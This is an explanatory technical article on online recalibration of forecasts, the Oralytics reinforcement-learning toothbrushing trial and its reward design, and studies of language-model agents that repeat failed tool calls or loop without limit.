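*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. It does not apply to any particular week or group. If intervals miss 5% of the time for adults and 55% for children, and children are a tenth of the cases, the overall miss rate is 10%. Researchers are working on methods that control the rate within groups, such as the one in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026).

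The original method also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast. When outcomes arrive late, the errors it learns from are old. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that intervals for forecasts further ahead may be slow to respond to a recent change. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a substitute that adjusts the forecasts when several versions of a model disagree about the same input. Its calculation leaves out a term that depends on outcomes because they are not yet available. Like other methods that rely on inputs, it could miss concept drift.

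### Recalibrating Covid-19 forecasts

During the pandemic, research teams sent weekly forecasts of deaths in each state to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each forecast was a set of quantiles. For example, deaths should be at or below the 95% quantile in 95% of weeks. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) went back through these forecasts in order and corrected each one using only earlier results.

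The method adds an offset to each quantile of the forecast. With a step size of 10 deaths, the offset for the 95% quantile rises by 9.5 when deaths exceed that quantile and falls by 0.5 when they don't, so it takes 19 falls to cancel one rise.

Correcting each quantile separately often gives impossible results, such as a 50% quantile of 120 deaths and a 60% quantile of 115. This happened in 87% of the time steps on average. Sorting the values can spoil the calibration, so Ding and colleagues average the conflicting values, here to 117.5, and publish that. They then check whether the published quantiles were high enough, but update the offsets from before the averaging. They prove that this keeps the quantiles in order and that, in the long run, outcomes fall at or below each quantile as often as they should.

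One team's forecasts for California from July 2020 to October 2022 were too low and too certain, but after correction, the one-week-ahead forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated. Across the researchers' experiments on epidemics and energy, the correction improved calibration significantly but made the forecasts little more informative, since the quantile loss, which also rewards precision, stayed about the same or improved slightly.

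The method's long-run guarantee still holds when feedback is delayed, but with a larger allowance for error. Feedback on a forecast four weeks ahead, for example, arrives three weeks later than feedback on a forecast one week ahead. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) adds a step to three existing methods, including that of Gibbs and Candès, and tests them on the CDC's weekly records of flu hospitalisations, among other data.

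### Correcting a model that must stay fixed

Online recalibration can respond to concept drift even when the model's own predictions don't change. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) tested this with a model that classifies images as cats or dogs. The researchers showed it the same 2,000 images 100 times and changed the labelling partway through. The model's prediction for each image stayed the same, but recalibration slightly improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. This was an artificial test in which every label arrived immediately.

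A single offset raises or lowers all the predictions together, so it cannot fix a model that ranks cases in the wrong order. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares recalibrating a loan-default model in every period with retraining it. According to the paper, retraining should separate good loans from bad ones better, but at a substantial cost.

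Recalibrating a medical device's predictions may still require a regulator's approval. The model's parameters stay fixed, but a patient with the same measurements could get a different risk estimate next week because the correction has changed. The device as a whole would no longer be locked, and somebody would have to test both the model and the rule that updates the correction.

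## A system that learns during use: the Oralytics toothbrushing trial

Oralytics, a smartphone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, learns which action to take, whereas online recalibration only corrects a forecast. The app decides whether to send a prompt, measures how well the person then brushes, and uses the result in later decisions. This is online reinforcement learning, in which software learns during use from the consequences of its actions.

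*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024, with about five people joining every two weeks. Each person took part for 70 days and received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushed, the system decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, so the analyses cover 72. The toothbrushes recorded no brushing after 48% of the decisions.

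Some prompts offered the chance of a gift for the participant or a favourite charity, and others gave feedback on earlier brushing or information about dental care, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022). The system decided only whether to send a prompt, and did not write the prompts or choose between them.

### How the system decides

The system needs a numerical measure of how well each decision turned out. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) start with the seconds a person spends brushing and subtract the seconds they spend pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130. The score cannot exceed 180, so the system gains nothing by getting people to brush longer than three minutes.

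Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, a simple type of reinforcement learning that considers the person's current situation but ignores the delayed effects of its actions. Such a system might send a prompt every time, because each one seems to help a little, until people stop reading them. The system tries to maximise a reward, so the researchers subtract a penalty from that reward when it sends a prompt to someone who has recently had one more than about 80% of the time. For people who already brush well, a penalty starts at about 50%. A more complex algorithm could have learned the delayed effects itself, but the researchers did not expect to have enough data for that.

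The system estimates how much a prompt would raise the reward from the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they have recently had, and whether they opened the app the day before. Let f(s) be these features for a person in situation s (plus a constant), and let β be the weights the system learns for them. The expected benefit of a prompt is f(s)·β. The system then uses Thompson sampling, which sends a prompt with a probability equal to the current probability that prompting helps:

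probability of a prompt = P(f(s)·β > 0 | H)

where H is all the data so far. If the uncertainty about the benefit follows a normal distribution, this probability depends only on the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. The ratio is 1, and the system sends a prompt 84% of the time. After a run of poor results, the estimate drops to −0.1 with a standard error of 0.1. The ratio is now −1, and the system sends a prompt 16% of the time.

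While the system is unsure, it explores, meaning it tries both actions often and learns from both. As evidence builds up, it settles on the better one. Because the choices are random, the system always has some comparable cases with and without a prompt, much as a hospital would if it withheld alerts at random. This protects it from the worst of the treatment feedback that can mislead a retrained hospital model.

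### What the design choices cost

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. Changing the algorithm partway through would have made it hard for others to know what the trial had tested. The researchers therefore fixed the learning rule and let only the weights change, so they had to make the following choices before they saw any results.

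The system updated its weights once a week, on Sunday mornings. Updating less often leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong, but a bad set of weights can stay in use for up to seven days and affect up to 336 decisions across the trial's 24 participants.

All participants shared one set of weights. A separate model for each person would have learned slowly from only 140 noisy results, and new participants would not have benefited from what the system had learned about others. Sharing weights, however, made the system less personalised. If prompts added 5 seconds of brushing for 60 participants and removed 5 seconds for the other 12, the average benefit would be 3.3 seconds, and the system would favour prompts for everyone unless its few features separated the two groups.

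After the trial, the researchers compared the two approaches in a simulation built from the participants' data. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with shared weights and 69.4 with separate ones. They conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but the gain was only 0.3 seconds. The simulation also assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing worse, because the researchers considered a negative effect nonsensical. It therefore cannot show how sharing weights would affect people who are put off by prompts. The trial's registry entry, as copied by the website Syfrah, does allow for negative effects.

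The researchers also smoothed the probabilities. Ordinary Thompson sampling asks only whether the benefit is above zero, so a tiny difference can have a large effect once the standard error is small. With a standard error of 0.01, an estimate of 0.02 leads to prompts 98% of the time and an estimate of −0.02 leads to prompts 2% of the time. Two runs of the same trial could end up with opposite policies by chance. Oralytics instead averages an S-shaped function of the benefit x over all its plausible values:

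ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c × exp(−bx)]^k

The parameters b, c and k set the shape of the curve. Benefits just above and just below zero now give nearly the same probability. But the system also sends fewer prompts than it otherwise would when the benefit is small but real.

L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest probabilities the system may use. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain that keeping both away from 0 and 1 lets the system continue to learn and gives researchers enough data on each action to analyse afterwards. Without a lower limit, an estimated benefit of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 would lead to about three prompts in ten million decisions. If prompts later began to work, the system would have almost no data from which to learn this. With a lower limit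 of, say, 20%, it would still send a prompt one time in five. But if prompts were useless in that situation, one decision in five would go against the evidence for as long as the system ran.

### Three fallbacks

A learning system can also fail because its data do not arrive or its software crashes. Oralytics had three fallbacks, all fixed before the trial:

- If a phone could not get a new schedule, the app used the last one it had saved. To make this possible, the system drew up a schedule each morning for up to 70 days ahead. It used current data for the first day and the latest known data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, it gave every prompt a 50% chance.
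- If the system could not draw up a schedule, it decided each prompt with a 50% chance, ignoring everything it had learned.
- If data for an update were missing or malformed, the system stored the record but did not learn from it.

All three were used. The paper dates some of the faults to late 2024, after the trial had ended, but this is evidently a misprint for 2023.

| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
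|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Could not read its database | 1 | 50% chance |
| 16–17 November | Learning service down | 23 | Saved schedule |
| 17 November | Could not read its database | 1 | 50% chance |
| 25–30 November | No data on app use | 1 | Left out of update |
| 15–16 December | No data on app use | 1 | Left out of update |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Learning service down | 24 | Saved schedule |
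| 21 February | Could not read its database | 5 | 50% chance |

The two outages affected at most 188 decisions, less than 2% of the trial's total. People still received prompts during the outages, based on slightly outdated information.

The fallbacks did not cover every fault. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that, early in the trial, staff noticed very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones had not waited long enough for them and had sent some people blank ones. The saved schedule presumably didn't help, because the phones had received a new, empty schedule. Staff found the problem on a dashboard, and the developers fixed it the next working day. The fault that spoiled seven people's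 data did more damage than the outages, because it removed 980 decisions from the analysis.

The monitoring was designed to catch technical failures. Trella and colleagues exclude distribution shift from their definition of a fault that compromises learning. Staff also checked daily whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts, but a system sending a normal number of useless prompts would pass that check. Only the learning algorithm could respond if prompts stopped working.

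### Did the system learn?

A system that updates its weights every week will change its behaviour even if it is only responding to noise. Trella and colleagues therefore checked whether its apparent discoveries could have arisen by chance. They picked 16 situations, such as an evening when someone had been brushing badly and had not opened the app. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. After each weekly update, they divided the estimated benefit in the real trial by its standard error and compared the result with the simulated values.

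They describe three of the situations in detail:

| Time | Recent brushing score | Recent prompts | App opened the day before | What the system came to estimate | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of the time | No | Prompts help | No |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of the time | Yes | Prompts don't help | No |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of the time | No | Prompts help | Yes |

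The second row is the best sign that the system could correct itself. Its starting assumption, though very uncertain, was that prompts had a benefit of about 53 seconds for people who had opened the app the day before. The results for these people overturned that assumption. The check was needed because the estimate in the third row had risen over the trial in a way that looked like learning.

This is moderate evidence, because the researchers judged the results by comparing plots, and with 16 situations, one might stand out by chance. The reliability of the simulations also depends on how accurately they model the participants. And a system can learn where prompts help without improving anyone's brushing much. Trella and colleagues left the trial's main analysis, of whether prompts improved brushing, to a later paper.

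The trial could not show whether learning was better than sending prompts at random, because every participant got the learning system. A second phase, which the researchers had planned for spring 2025, will have a control group. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, it will enrol 230 adults from community dental clinics in California for 19 weeks. Half will get the app's coaching and half ordinary instruction, with the same toothbrush. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027, so there are no results yet. The second phase will measure only the effect of the coaching as a whole, because no group will get the same prompts at random times.

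A trial of text messages to encourage walking did include such a group. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. Daily steps rose 19% in the group for which a Thompson-sampling system chose the messages, 1.6% in the group that got random messages, and 3.9% in the group that got only a weekly question about their mood.

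This is encouraging, but the learning system also sent more messages. The random group got no motivational message on 24% of days, compared with 9% for the learning group, and messages about step counts showed a similar difference. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from sending more messages rather than better ones. If so, a fixed rule to send one every day might have done nearly as well.

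### When prompts stop working

Oralytics gives old and new data equal weight when it updates. This is sensible if the effect of a prompt stays the same, but if the effect declines, the system takes longer to adjust the more successful it has been. For example, prompts might have an average benefit of 0.2 over the first 1,000 decisions, then −0.2 once people tire of them. After another 500 decisions, the overall average is still about +0.07. It reaches zero only 1,000 decisions after the change, and even then ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt half the time.

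With 24 participants, 1,000 decisions take three weeks. The lower limit on exploration does not speed this up. It keeps new evidence about both actions arriving, but the old evidence still outweighs the new.

Oralytics can respond quickly to covariate shift. Its features describe the person's past week, with recent days counting more, so if someone starts brushing badly, the chance of a prompt can change the next day. Under concept drift, where the same situation now calls for a different action, the system has to relearn its weights. It also has no feature for how long someone has been in the trial. If prompts help newcomers but bore people who have been in the trial longer, the system can detect this only indirectly, for example when bored people stop opening the app.

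A system can adapt faster by giving old results less weight or none. A sliding window uses only the most recent decisions, such as the last 200. Discounting keeps every result but multiplies its weight by a number slightly below 1 each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a result counts half as much after 69 further decisions.

Forgetting makes the estimates noisier because they rest on less data. In the Oralytics trial, a typical participant's brushing scores had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. The table uses that figure and assumes the system sends a prompt half the time.

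| Method | Decisions after the change before the average benefit reaches zero | Standard error of the benefit just before the change |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 decisions count equally | 1,000 | 3.9 seconds |
| Sliding window of 200 | 100 | 8.8 seconds |
| Discounting by 0.99 | 69 | 8.8 seconds |

If a prompt really adds 5 seconds, the system that remembers everything has a 10% chance of estimating that prompts do harm. With either method of forgetting, the chance is 28%, so the system would repeatedly abandon prompts that work and then return to them.

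The amount of past data the system keeps also has to suit how often it updates. With 24 participants and one update a week, a window of 200 decisions would discard 136 of the 336 new results before the system learned from them. The window would also hold only one example of a situation that comes up once in 200 decisions. Keeping all the data was probably the right choice in a trial where each person takes part for only ten weeks. The case for discarding old data would be stronger in an app that people use for years.

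### When the reward improves but health does not

A learning system adjusts its recommendations to increase the reward it is given. If the reward stops tracking the real goal, every update can look like a success while users get no healthier. Discarding old data does not help, because the recent data are misleading too.

The goal of Oralytics is to prevent dental disease, but its reward measures brushing. A measure of brushing can improve without any reduction in disease, as happened in a trial of text messages for parents, which did not involve a learning system. Borrelli, Endrighi and colleagues (2025), in *Parent-Targeted Oral Health Text Messaging for Underserved Children Attending Pediatric Clinics*, compared messages about dental care with messages about reading and child safety. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reports that the dental messages made the use of fluoride toothpaste more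 likely and improved the parents' own brushing, but had no effect on tooth decay in the children after two years. The parents reported these habits themselves, so some of the improvement may have been in their reports rather than their behavior. A system rewarded for such reports would have received a higher reward for sending the dental messages, even though they did not reduce decay.

Data from the toothbrush's sensors is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire, but it doesn't measure decay. The second phase of Oralytics will not measure decay either, since its main outcome is how often and how long people brush.

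The reward can be even further from the goal. The same research group tested MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults use less cannabis. Trella and colleagues report that its learning system received rewards when participants engaged with the app and its messages. The system could therefore earn high rewards by sending messages that people enjoy reading but don't act on. Engagement is practical to use because the app can record it every day, and people can't benefit from messages they never open, but someone has to check separately whether cannabis use is falling.

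In the walking trial, participants' phones counted their steps, and the researchers gave no instructions about how much to carry them. A message about walking could have raised the count just by reminding people to take their phones along. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) tested a system that sent daily texts to people with diabetes and was rewarded based on data from electronic pill bottles. After adjustment for differences between the groups, people who got the texts took 13.6 percentage points more of their medication than people who got none (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This measure is closer to the real goal, since the pills are known to work, but the researchers left the effect on long-term health to future studies.

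A team can guard against this failure by periodically measuring the real goal, such as through yearly dental examinations, and by keeping a comparison group that does not use the system. If brushing scores rise but decay does not fall, the team has to change the reward. The system cannot make that correction itself because it could not detect the problem from its data.

### Why prompts suit this kind of learning

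Letting software experiment is reasonable in this setting. An unnecessary toothbrushing prompt usually causes a moment's annoyance, and the system can choose differently twelve hours later. It usually has the result of each choice by the next morning, and each person provides up to 140 results.

An operation happens once and can't be undone. Its result may take months to appear, and meanwhile the system would go on recommending it. At the Oralytics example's rate of 48 decisions a day, even a 30-day delay would mean 1,440 more decisions. A minimum rate of exploration would mean deliberately giving some patients the treatment that the evidence suggests is worse. No hospital could fall back on a coin toss to decide who gets surgery when a database fails. A system that changed its treatment advice every week would also be hard to fit into the rules for approving medical devices.

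This distinction has exceptions. Health apps lose many of their users, and if a prompt annoys someone into deleting the app, the system can't undo that. Some medical decisions are frequent and easy to adjust. Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have side effects, as a drug can, researchers restrict the available actions according to the patient's current state. A learning system might then choose between two doses that a doctor already considers safe for that patient. It would not have the option of withholding antibiotics from a patient with signs of sepsis, however uncertain its estimates were.

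## Software agents that repeat an action that has just failed

A language-model agent uses software tools to take actions, such as looking up a contact or saving a file, and reads the results. A program called the harness runs the actions and decides what goes into the model's context. Oralytics responds to failure by changing its parameters once a week, but an agent's parameters usually stay the same throughout a task, so it can respond to failure only through its context.

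The harness starts by giving the model its instructions, the goal and a list of available tools. The model writes an action. The harness runs it, adds the action and its result to the context, and asks for the next action. If C(t) is the context at step t, a(t) the action and o(t) the result, then

C(t+1) = C(t) + a(t) + o(t)

When an action fails, o(t) is an error message. It arrives immediately, whereas a hospital may wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back. The message is usually reliable because it comes from the software that tried to run the action.

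Error messages do not always help an agent correct a failed action. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, describes a small model that had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. The model converted the distance correctly but tried to save the answer as `str(54.6806)`, apparently code where the tool required a plain value, and got an error message. It made exactly the same call four more times and ran out of steps. This was the worst task in the experiment, but about 31% of that model's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action.

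### How an error message changes the next action

Gumaan tested six language models in a simulated office with 12 tools. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on his laptop. He took correct tool calls and broke them, for example by leaving out a required argument or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" instead of 2026-09-19. He then compared how likely each model was to write the broken call before the attempt and after the harness recorded the call and its error message. He could measure this without having the models generate text, because a language model assigns a probability to any text.

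He calls the difference the corrective gain. If C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed call and e is the error message, then

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + a + e)

A positive G means that the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call, which is why harnesses include the record. G was negative for all six models and for at least 90% of the individual calls. It averaged −17.4 in natural logarithms, so the record made the failed call about 35 million times as likely. The factor can be this large because the exact text of a broken call was extremely unlikely to begin with. It works out to about 2.8 for each of the call's tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

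Two other measures are easier to interpret. Gumaan calculated the failed call's share of the combined probability of that call, the correct call and two other wrong ones. On average, this share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. He also checked how often the model would write the failed call exactly under greedy decoding, where it always chooses the most likely next token. The rate was 0% before the attempt and 19% after it.

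| Model | Parameters | Share among four calls, before | Share among four calls, after | Exact repeats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 600 million | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

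Nearly all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, so the average of 19% is misleading. The failed call's share still rose in all six models. The correct call also became more likely, because most of its text is the same as the failed call's, but the failed call gained much more.

Gumaan also tested three of the models on repairing short Python programs, each with one deliberate mistake. Python itself generated the error messages, so his own wording could not have influenced the result. The failed program again became more likely, by a similar factor per token.

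### The text of the call and the news that it failed

The record of a failure puts the text of the call into the context, and it also tells the model that the call did not work. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. The corrective gain then splits into two parts:

effect of the text = log P(a | C + a + n) − log P(a | C)

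effect of the news = log P(a | C + a + e) − log P(a | C + a + n)

The two effects add up to −G. In the tool-calling experiment, the text accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4, or 83%. News of the failure made a repeat slightly more likely when it should have made one less likely, perhaps because the error messages mentioned the tool and its arguments again. In program repair, the news did make a repeat slightly less likely, so the models were not simply ignoring error messages, but the effect of the text was typically about 61 times as large.

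A likely cause is that language models tend to copy text already in their context. Components called induction heads find an earlier passage that matches the current text and continue in the same way. This helps a model use a name consistently through a long document, but it also makes an agent more likely to repeat a failed call that is still in its context.

Changing how the harness reported the failure gave results that fit this explanation. A longer error message that named the argument the model should have used made no measurable difference. A message that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely, and so did recording the same failure two or three times. The model was much less likely to make the original call when the context contained a different failed call in its place.

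### Comparing the remedies

If an agent repeats a failed call because it is copying the call from its context, the harness can keep the call out of the context or prevent the model from writing it again. Gumaan tried both, along with two better-known remedies.

The harness can describe the failure without quoting the call, for example by reporting that an attempt to create an event failed because an argument was badly formatted. In the six-model experiment, this removed 76% of the increase in the failed call's log-probability. In tests on two of the models, a note stating only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from describing the failure.

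Blocking stops the model from repeating a failed call as it writes, without changing the context. If the model has written all but the last token of a failed call, the harness sets the probability of that last token to zero. Blocking the first token would also prevent many corrected calls, because they often begin the same way.

The harness can also add an instruction not to repeat failed calls, or it can delete the failed attempt and prompt the model again. In tests on the same two models, the instruction barely changed the probability of a repeat.

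Gumaan tested what happens when a model makes its own mistakes by having the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempt 24 tasks with each remedy, using greedy decoding and at most six steps.

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 10 |
| Also told the model not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 14 |
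| Described the failure without the call | 16% | 8% | 8 |
| Recorded the call and blocked it | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| Described the failure and blocked the call | 7% | 4% | 8 |
| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 67% | 8 |

Deletion did worst because it also removes the record of the failure. The context returns to exactly what it was before the attempt, and with greedy decoding the same context always produces the same action. The 80% rate is about as high as it could be, because if one step succeeds and the other five fail in the same way, four of the five failures repeat the first. A model that chooses tokens partly at random would have some chance of choosing a different action, so this result does not rule out restarting in general.

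Blocking reduced repeats more than any other single remedy, but the model did not solve any more tasks. In the conversion task, the blocked model kept making the same faulty call, with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. These calls all failed, though none was an exact repeat. Repetition was not the model's only problem, since 18% of its actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call.

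The instruction not to repeat gave the best success rate, although Gumaan argues that it is not a remedy for repetition. With only 24 tasks, the fall in exact repeats could easily be due to chance. The gain of four solved tasks is less likely to be due to chance, but he has no explanation for it. He writes in one place that describing the failure raised task success, but his results contradict this.

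Blocking repeated calls can also prevent a correct action. If a file service is down for a few seconds, the agent should send the same request again. If an agent fails to save a file because the folder does not exist, the same call will work once the agent has created the folder. A harness should therefore block a call only while the conditions that made it fail still hold. This is easier to determine for a misspelled argument than for a fault in another system.

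### Mistakes the model would have made anyway

Most of these results come from broken calls that Gumaan wrote himself. This let him give every model the same test, but the model would hardly ever have made many of these calls on its own. A deployed agent mostly fails on actions that it had assigned a high probability of being right.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, shows that this difference matters. He tested eight models, again with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When he constructed the failed moves himself, the earlier result reappeared in weaker form. Under greedy decoding, the models chose the failed move in 12% of cases before the attempt and 23% after it. Four models clearly became more likely to repeat the move, but the Llama model became less likely to. The increase was clear for illegal moves but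 uncertain for legal moves that lost the game.

He then tested failed moves that each model had ranked among its top three choices. Recording the failure made the models less likely to repeat these moves. Greedy decoding produced the move in 66% of cases before the attempt and 32% after it.

Sorting all the moves by how likely they were before the attempt explains the reversal. The table shows how often greedy decoding would produce the failed move.

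| Probability before the attempt | Before the attempt | Move and error recorded | Failure described without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

When the harness records a failed move, the move's probability shifts towards a middling level, so unlikely moves become more likely and likely ones less likely. Across all the moves tested, a difference of 1 in log-probability per token before the attempt corresponded to a difference of only 0.18 afterwards. If one single-token move had been 55 times as likely as another, it would be only about twice as likely once the harness had recorded the failure.

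The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 in the tool-calling experiment therefore mainly shows that a harness can suggest a bad action to a model by placing it in the context, not that agents repeat their own mistakes more often because they see the error message. When the mistake is the model's own, keeping a record of it seems to reduce repeats, but many remain. The same analysis explains why deleting the record does so badly, since deletion returns the model to the state in the "before" column, where it would make a likely mistake 91% of the time. Gumaan has not repeated the analysis with tool calls, but the results from his 24 office tasks fit it, since recording the failure led to far fewer repeats than deleting it.

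This weakens the case for describing failures without quoting them. The description prevents repeats of moves the model would not have made anyway, but for likely moves it works less well than the full record. When two of the models played whole games, 72% of failed moves were exact repeats with the full record, 75% with the description and 94% with deletion. Blocking cut this to 3%, but the models made other illegal moves instead, and the share of all their moves that were illegal was about 79%, compared with about 81% with the full record. These models were too weak at the games to show whether any remedy would help a competent player.

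The tendency to copy a failed move seems to come from a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Gumaan compared published versions of OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model, from several stages of training. The version with no training in following instructions already became more likely to repeat constructed failures. Most of this tendency disappeared after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The evidence comes from one small model and one set of training data, but it suggests that training can reduce the problem, as can changes to the harness.

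Both papers are preprints by the same author, who found the effect only in models far smaller than those behind most commercial agents.

### Do larger models get stuck less often?

*TIDE* (2026) measured repetition in 17 models, some very large, on puzzles, simulated household tasks and online shopping. It counts a loop when an agent returns to the same situation by the same actions at least twice in a row. An action that changes nothing counts as a return. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repetitions, excluding the first time round. Four of the six actions by the model that failed to save its file were repeats of a failed one, so its loop ratio would be 67%.

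The table gives loop ratios for some of the models as percentages. FrozenLake is a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes.

| Model | Stacking blocks | FrozenLake | Sudoku | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 51.0 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
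| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

*TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family consistently loop less. Its figures mostly support this, but on FrozenLake the larger Qwen3 and Llama models both looped more than the smaller ones. Extra reasoning before each action did not reliably reduce looping either. The reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4 had a loop ratio of 35.7% in the shopping task, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary version.

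The very low rates for DeepSeek and Gemini are good evidence that agents can keep failures in the context without repeating them. But those rates come from text environments with fairly simple actions. Agents that operate a computer or phone by looking at its screen had more trouble. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had a loop ratio of 32.6% on Android phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was only 1.4% on one set of desktop tasks, but 21.6% on another set that used Windows. For most of the agents, roughly half of the looping actions on the first set of desktop tasks were clicks. An agent that misjudges where a button is may click beside it repeatedly, and often no error message appears when it misses.

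Runs with loops usually went much worse than runs without them. It is unclear how much of this difference the loops caused, because a hard task can cause both loops and failure. *TIDE* also links loops to overconfidence, since models assigned most of their probability to a single action while looping. This overconfidence could be a result of the repetition as well as a cause. In Gumaan's tool-calling experiment, each recorded failure of the same call made the model more likely to write it again.

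These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. XiangqiBench, a recent benchmark, tests leading models on Chinese chess. Gumaan reports that under one set of rules, rejected moves made up a third of all calls in failed attempts and about a fifteenth in successful ones. Strong models therefore still make many invalid moves in failed attempts, though these moves are not necessarily repeats.

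Gumaan cites a study by Zenkri and Brock in which making an agent's observations less accurate raised its success rate on a mechanical puzzle by a factor of up to 2.85. Zenkri and Brock traced the improvement to fewer repetitive loops. The imperfect observations may have varied the agent's context and so led it to try different actions. Using this as a remedy would be risky, because an agent with poor observations can also misjudge what its actions have done.

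### Loops in the program around the model

A model that rarely repeats itself can still run forever if the harness keeps calling it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model, a tool or another agent with no effective limit on the number of repetitions.

Their scanner reads a project's code without running it and finds parts of the program that can lead back to themselves, including through ready-made agent frameworks. It then checks whether a limit applies to the whole repeated path. The scanner flagged 340 candidates, which a language model reduced to 74. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects.

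That is only 0.7% of the projects, but it is a minimum. The researchers found seven more cases when they reviewed warnings from two other tools, which had examined only the 264 projects with candidates. The study shows that these programs could run without limit, but not that any did. Most of the loops would normally end when the model gave a usable answer.

| Type of loop | Number |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
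| Continuing as long as the model requests tools | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other with no limit on turns | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Other | 5 |

One of the retry loops was in a project called LiteRAG, which asks a model for a plan and tries to read the answer. If the answer is in the wrong format, the program ignores the error and asks again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If it sends the same request each time, the model has no information about the failure to help it correct its answer, which is also the problem with deleting a failed attempt.

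When the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by Nvidia tells it that something went wrong by adding an instruction to respond with a real output. The program then tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt adds to the model's context, and in 19 of the 68 cases, such growth could eventually fill it.

A better model would make both loops less likely to continue, but neither program guarantees that they will end. By contrast, the harness in Gumaan's office tasks always stopped after six steps, though the model could still waste five of them on one faulty call. The scanner would not have flagged that harness, because Hou and colleagues exclude agents that merely fail to make progress.

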